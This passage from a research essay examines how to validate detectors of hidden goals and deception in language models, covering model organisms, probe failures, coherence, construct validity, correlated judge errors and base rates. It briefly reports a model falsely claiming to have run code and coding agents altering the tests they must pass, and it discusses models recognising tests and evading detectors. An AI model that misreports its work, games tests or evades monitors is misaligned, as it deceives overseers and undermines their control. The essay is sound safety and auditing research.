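| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Expression rates can't explain differences this large. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the training data makes directly trained models easier to read. Students learn from answers in the teacher's ordinary style, so they may not pick up traces of the artificial style.

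The ranking of the methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model, although integrated DPO came last or nearly last with both the oracle and steering. Mixing in unrelated data reduced the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, increased it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a consistent reduction, but they didn't hold the strength of the behaviour constant.

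Shuffling the training data hardly changed the results, which suggests that the differences between methods aren't just luck. But the researchers tested this only on the cake models, which were already hard to read, so the results had less room to vary.

The models are small and their quirks harmless, so the exact figures may not apply to a large model with a concealed goal. A student that is hard to read may still be unrealistic, because it learned from data made to transmit one behaviour, and nobody has a collection of confirmed natural goals to compare it with. The experiment strengthens AuditBench's finding that a tool's success depends on the training method, because it matched the expression rates.

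### Damage to ability

Two models can show a behaviour equally often even though one has lost much of its general ability. In *How to train your model organism*, two cake models from the Lottery both showed the trained behaviour in about 71% of cases, but one repeated itself in ordinary chat while the other answered normally.

The study therefore compares each model with its base model on general knowledge, chat quality and how natural the reasoning looks. For the last of these, a judge tries to tell the two models' solutions to school maths problems apart, and should be right only half the time if the training has left no detectable difference between them. The study also measures how much the average activation difference reveals about the training.

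The researchers applied these measures to 80 of the Pando models, which make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. The original models kept 85.7% of the base model's chat quality but scored only 46.7% for natural reasoning, on a scale where 100% means indistinguishable from the base model. Retraining the same rules with DPO significantly improved general knowledge, chat quality and reasoning.

They then repeated the Pando test with nine tools, including the logit lens, which translates a model's activations directly into words it might output. The logit lens's success at recovering the rule tended to improve more where retraining had restored more knowledge and chat quality. Changes in the validation scores explained about a quarter of the variation in that improvement.

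Among 19 Lottery models, the logit lens also worked better on those with more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.9. The real uncertainty is larger because the models share one base model and only three behaviours.

A third set of models gave mixed results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to make medical decisions biased by a patient's gender, age or race. Among the race-bias models, a tool related to the logit lens recovered more about the bias from those with better medical accuracy. Among the gender-bias models, it recovered less from those with better chat quality. These are different measures of ability, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that more capable models aren't always easier to interpret.

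### Models that contradict themselves

A label such as "wants power" also assumes that a model has a reasonably stable goal. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested this with 175 questions whose answers should not vary, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and a language model sorted the answers into groups that no single speaker could sincerely combine. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the spread is

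$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. Twenty answers split evenly between two positions give exactly 2, and a split of 19 to 1 gives about 1.2.

Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code, which other researchers use to study broad misalignment, averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities.

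Another version was trained on answers that were individually harmless but together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier researchers had reported that it adopted a Hitler persona, but Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about its own identity. A detector labelled "believes it is Hitler" could therefore score well on questions about the model's identity even if it detected only a tendency to mention him.

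Loss of ability may explain some of the contradictions. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 94% to 78% for the insecure-code model, and to 74% for another of the least coherent models. But most of the other fine-tuned models kept their accuracy and still contradicted themselves more than the ordinary models. The questions may also favour ordinary models, because their developers trained them towards many of the answers the researchers considered clear-cut.

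In a small trial, mixing harmless data into the training of two politically slanted models restored their coherence. Longer reasoning in the training answers only partly helped other models.

### Why realistic training has opposite effects

More realistic training made the Lottery behaviours harder to find with the activation oracle and steering, but the logit lens worked better on models that had stayed closer to their base. *How to train your model organism* reused some of the Lottery models, so differences between the models can't fully explain the contrasting results.

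Oracles and steering may benefit from the strong trace that narrow training leaves, which distillation and integrated training seem to weaken, whereas the logit lens relies on the model's own way of turning activations into words, which damage from training could disrupt. A model with less damage might then have a weaker trace but produce more readable words under the logit lens. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Lottery paper also applied the logit lens to activation differences, where a strong trace should have helped.

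"Realistic" can also describe either how the behaviour entered the model or how much else the training changed, and these are separate properties. A model could learn a quirk from a few altered examples scattered through its normal training, keep all its abilities and be very hard to interpret. Another model could keep its abilities after narrow training but still carry an obvious trace of that training.

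Both findings are also correlations across models that differ in several ways. A method from the same study would allow a more direct test. The researchers moved a fine-tuned model's weights $W_{\text{tgt}}$ part of the way back to the base model's weights $W_0$:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{tgt}}$$

In one age-bias model, reducing $q$ from 1 to 0.8 barely changed the rate of biased answers, while smaller values of $q$ brought the model's medical accuracy and reasoning closer to the base model's. A tester could run the oracle and the logit lens on several versions of the model with different values of $q$ but equal rates of biased answers. If preserving the model's abilities helps the logit lens, its results should improve as $q$ falls. If both tools did worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because lowering $q$ also shrinks the activation difference.

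Until someone explains the pattern, testers can't correct for unrealistic training by subtracting a fixed amount from a tool's score. They can test the tool on several kinds of model and report the full range of scores. They could also include behaviours that nobody planted. Researchers found one in Qwen3.6, which falsely claimed to have run code.

### A checklist for makers

Fixing one fault can cause another. Mixing in ordinary data restored coherence in the politically slanted models, but it weakened the false beliefs in a small Llama model. In the medical models, it made the reasoning easier to distinguish from the base model's in all six comparisons. Makers should therefore repeat every check on the final version. They should also hold back some tests until then, because a model tuned to pass certain tests may still be unrealistic in other ways.

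| Check | What to measure | What a poor result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Expression rate | How often the behaviour appears on prompts that should trigger it, matched across the models being compared | Investigators missed a behaviour that rarely appeared, or found one model's behaviour only because it was stronger |
| Untriggered rate | How often it appears on unrelated prompts, and on the same prompts with only the trigger removed | The model learned a general habit instead of the conditional behaviour on its label |
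| General ability | Knowledge, chat quality and skill in the relevant field, compared with the base model | Damage from training helped or hindered the tool |
| Coherence | Whether repeated answers to clear questions contradict one another | The model has no stable goal or belief that matches the label |
| Activation traces | Whether the average activation difference on unrelated text reveals the training | The tool recognised the subject of the training data |
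| Several training methods | Results for the same behaviour after demonstrations, documents, preference training and distillation, on more than one base model | The tool's success depends on one way of making the model |
| Situations unlike training | Behaviour where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different choices, and whether a belief survives a challenge | The label names the wrong goal, or a belief that the model holds only in some contexts |

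## Combining the evidence into a claim of limited scope

A tester who has tried all four substitutes may have expert labels that agree with the detector, a student that learned from the detector's examples, some correct forecasts and a detection rate for implanted goals. None of these measures accuracy against the truth, and neither would their average. Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests in the 1950s and worked out how to argue for one interpretation of a score over the alternatives.

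### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use the term "construct" for a postulated attribute, such as anxiety, that has no accepted criterion. In their example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to claim that X predicts sweating. But if a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition. The psychologist then needs results that the two interpretations predict differently. X also correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which counts against the ambition interpretation.

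Such predictions come from a set of assumed laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl call this set a nomological network. They give more weight to successful predictions about very different behaviours than to many predictions about similar ones. For example, psychologists built one scale using psychiatric patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot somebody also scored high on it, and so did professional actors. Nobody would define the trait by either group, but clinicians who knew the scale could predict both results.

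When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may be faulty. Researchers can revise the theory, but they then have to test the revision on fresh data. Likewise, if a probe for the initiative misses some positions and the tester then decides that those positions never involved the initiative, the tester has to check that revision on new positions.

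Cronbach and Meehl conclude, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They ask test developers to report the proposed interpretation, how well they think the evidence supports it, and the evidence itself. A detector's developers could report the same three things.

### Agreement and separation

Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) turned part of this argument into a procedure. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations. Convergent validity requires that different methods agree when they measure the same trait. Discriminant validity requires that these correlations be higher than those between different traits, even traits measured by the same method.

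In one of their examples, attitudes towards fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64 in interviews, which suggests a general attitude to authority. But the researchers also used a checklist of traits, and its results for bosses did not agree with those from the interviews. The high correlation probably came largely from the interview method.

For a deception detector, the traits might be deception, role-play and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The methods might be a probe, a person who reads the transcript, and an experiment that changes what the model believes about its listener. The probe's deception score should then agree more closely with the reader's verdicts on deception than with the probe's own sycophancy score. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise scores studies on whether they can distinguish strategic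 deception from sycophancy.

A detector can pass the first half of the procedure and fail the second. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes to read from a model's activations whether a restaurant review was positive about the service. In the training data, opinions of the service and the food usually matched. Among probes with statistically equivalent accuracy in one model, changing only a review's opinion of the food moved the "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between their scores for good and bad service. The most accurate probes all responded strongly to changes in the opinion of the service, so they would have passed a test of convergence alone. The opinion of the food had much less effect on the scores when the training data no longer linked the two opinions.

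Deception probes may have a similar fault. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes trained on narrow sets of examples appear to rely on hedging and shorter replies, though more varied training data helped. A tester can check for this by changing the length or tone of an answer without changing whether it is honest. Cronbach and Meehl also use a correlation to estimate roughly the minimum share of a creativity test's variation that is irrelevant to creativity, and the same calculation applies to probes. If a probe's score correlates at 0.40 with reply length, and the tester defines deception as independent of length, at least 16% of the reliable variation in the score is irrelevant to deception.

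### Where the comparison with psychology strains

Some of this carries over easily to language models. Cronbach and Meehl describe experimenters who induce a state in people, such as personal involvement in a task, and check whether a test detects it. Researchers who build model organisms use the same approach, and they can also rerun a model from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person.

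But construct validation also requires a shared theory. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the same evidence may convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it doesn't. Researchers have no agreed theory of goals in language models, so a claim about a goal detector has to state which behaviour the goal is supposed to predict.

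Psychologists can also test hundreds of people who are largely independent of one another. Someone testing a detector of strategic concepts can find as many chess positions as they need for a single network, but goals are properties of whole models, which are fewer and often closely related. Thirty fine-tuned versions of Llama, for example, provide less independent evidence than thirty separately trained models.

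The four substitutes also don't all measure the same trait. Expert labels show how people use a word, while teachability shows that examples share a pattern a learner can use. A vector can therefore pass a teaching test and fail an intervention test without contradiction. Agreement among all four would be encouraging, but it would not amount to four measurements of the same trait.

Finally, a language model may lack the fairly stable attitudes that psychologists can usually assume a person has. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked language models to advise households on paying for cleaner water, using methods that economists developed for goods without a market price. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting for an annual tax of $3,000 in every run for a household with an income of $75,000. When asked for the most a household with an income of $100,000 should pay,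 it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650. A detector that reported how much Haiku values clean water could therefore be right for the voting question and wrong for the question about the maximum payment.

Two newer models passed all the tests of economic consistency that Alexander and Kling could score. But Alexander and Kling note that a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, so consistent answers aren't necessarily correct.

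### When the substitutes share a source of error

Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between very different methods is better evidence that a measurement is valid than agreement between very similar ones, which mainly shows that it is repeatable. A tester who combines substitutes for a right answer should therefore ask what could make them all wrong at once.

Chess masters who label king safety and the programmers who wrote Stockfish's formula for it share a vocabulary learned from much the same books, so a probe's agreement with both is less than two independent confirmations. In the teaching experiments by Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero's search selected the examples and determined the correct answers, so a peculiarity of its play could affect both the teaching and the testing.

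With language models, the shared source is often another language model. In AuditBench, for example, Claude models were both investigators and judges. Using judges from different companies doesn't remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. If every pair of $n$ judges had the same correlation $r$, their average verdict would be about as precise as that of

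$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent judges. For ten judges and $r = 0.21$ this is about 3.5, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five. Ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where a corrected analysis did not. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more correlated errors among more accurate models.

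A different kind of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models and specialised decision models agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found the same kind of effect across whole benchmarks. They ran 53 models on dozens of benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two benchmarks' shared use of a language-model judge was a better predictor of similar rankings than their claim to measure the same concept.

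Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how often judges make the same mistakes. For deception or hidden goals, most trusted examples would be implants, and judges may share different mistakes on natural cases. Testers can also include evidence that doesn't require anyone to interpret a transcript. For example, a program can score the test of the model's answers to a distrustful Alice.

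### What a positive result means

In this invented example, a tester has trained 100 models to pursue hidden goals, using 20 goals and five training methods. The tester also has 300 clean models, which went through similar training but were not given a hidden goal. The detector flags 90 of the 100 models with hidden goals and none of the clean ones.

A detector that raises no alarms on 300 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If the true rate is $f$ and the models are independent, the chance of no alarms is $(1-f)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $f$ is about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

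Now suppose that a developer runs the detector on 10,000 new models, that 1 in 100 has a goal of this kind, and that the true false-alarm rate is 1%. The detector flags 90 of the 100 models with the goal and 99 of the 9,900 without it, so 90 of its 189 alarms are right, or 48%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models with the goal and $d$ is the detection rate,

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

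If the detector finds only 30% of natural goals, 30 of 129 alarms (23%) are correct. A model it doesn't flag then still has a 0.7% chance of having the goal, compared with 1% before the test.

The implants support only the 90% detection rate in this calculation, and only for goals and training methods like those tested. Even then, the rate may differ greatly between training methods. Suppose that the detector found all 20 models for two of the methods, 19 and 18 for two others, and 13 for the fifth. If the fifth method most resembles ordinary training, 65% is a better guess than 90% for natural goals, though still a guess.

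The 1% limit comes from the clean models and is valid only if they are independent. If they were all versions of ten base models, and versions of the same base model always gave the same result, the tester would have only ten independent observations and the limit would be about 26%. The actual false-alarm rate could also be far below 1%. If it were 0.1%, about 90% of alarms would be correct at the higher detection rate and 75% at the lower one.

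The experiment doesn't support the figure of 1 model in 100, because the tester chose how many models to implant. The 30% is also unsupported, though a drop of that size is plausible because the activation oracle did much worse on the Model Organism Lottery's integrated models than on its other directly trained models.

The absence of alarms on the 300 clean models may itself be a reason for concern. If they resemble ordinary models, and 1 in 100 ordinary models has a natural goal of this kind, about three of them should have one. A detector that finds 90% of natural goals would raise no alarms on the 300 only about 7% of the time, while one that finds 30% would raise none about 41% of the time. The result is therefore mild evidence that natural goals are rarer than the tester assumed or that the detector tends to miss them. If the detector had correctly flagged a natural goal in one of these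 models, the tester would have counted that as a false alarm.

### What each substitute can certify

Certifying a claim about a detector means giving enough evidence for it within a stated range of cases. The table lists the most that a tester can certify with each substitute when using suitable controls.

| Substitute | What it certifies | What it leaves open | Typical failure | Sign of that failure |
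|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels, games | The detector applies a term as these judges do, on similar positions | Whether the network uses the concept | The detector repeats the judges' mistakes | A second panel or a solver contradicts both |
| Expert labels, language models | The detector agrees with these readers about similar transcripts | What the model intended, and deception it never wrote down | The labels treat role-play as deception | The model drops the claim when told to stop role-playing |
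| Teachability, games | The chosen positions share something that helps a learner with new ones | What they share, and whether the network uses it | The positions are just good general lessons | Learners improve as much on random positions |
| Teachability, language models | The chosen cases help a learner predict the model's answers | Whether the detector's label describes the pattern | The learner picks up a superficial rule, such as a trigger name | The predictions fail when only the trigger changes |
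| Behavioural prediction, games | The attributed concept forecasts moves better than its listed rivals in the tested positions | Other positions, and the internal cause | The program uses a shortcut that works in ordinary play | An adversary finds positions where the forecasts fail |
| Behavioural prediction, language models | The attributed goal forecasts choices better than its listed rivals in the tested situations | What the model does when it believes nobody is watching | The model recognises the test | Its choices change with hints that it is being tested |
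| Model organisms, games | How often the detector finds planted preferences of this kind | Concepts without a formula, and preferences from ordinary training | The network learned a substitute, such as early castling | It still castles when that exposes the king |
| Model organisms, language models | How often the detector finds these behaviours after these kinds of training | Goals that nobody planted | The detector recognises traces of the training | Its success falls sharply with another training method |

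### Two model claims

The first claim is about the AlphaZero concept behind the bishop manoeuvre, in which the bishop provokes a pawn move before retreating to e3. The evidence comes from the teaching experiments by Schut and colleagues.

This vector picks out positions in which AlphaZero's preferred moves share something that a learner can use. An earlier version of AlphaZero trained on some of these positions and became better at matching the final version's moves in others. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none of four such puzzles before a lesson and in two of four new ones afterwards, but luck or practice could easily explain the improvement. Both tests used AlphaZero to select the examples and counted its moves as the right answers. This evidence does not show what the positions have in common, or whether AlphaZero uses the vector to choose its moves.

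The claim leaves the concept unnamed. To call it "initiative", a tester would need masters to label fresh positions without seeing the detector's output, and the vector would have to match their labels for initiative better than their labels for related ideas, such as space or attack. To claim that AlphaZero uses the concept, the tester would also need a successful intervention on the activations, with random vectors as a control.

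The second claim uses the invented results from the base-rate example.

At the stated cut-off, the detector flagged 90 of 100 models that its testers had trained to pursue one of 20 listed goals. For each of the five training methods, it flagged between 13 and 20 of the 20 models. It flagged none of 300 independently trained models without a planted goal, so its false-alarm rate on models of that kind is probably below 1%. The testers do not know how common goals like the planted ones are in ordinary models or how often the detector would find them there. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate a model further, but other checks are still needed when the detector flags nothing.

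A shorter claim, such as "the detector finds 90% of hidden goals", would omit that the result applies only to implanted goals. The longer claim would need fresh evidence if the developer changed the cut-off, moved to a new family of models or began training models to avoid alarms.

Some developers may need a narrower detector. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing specific behaviours of current models to detect, even though this differs from detecting strategic deception. For example, a developer might want a detector for coding agents that alter the tests they are supposed to pass. A program can find such changes by comparing the test files before and after the agent's work, so the developer could score the detector against ground truth.
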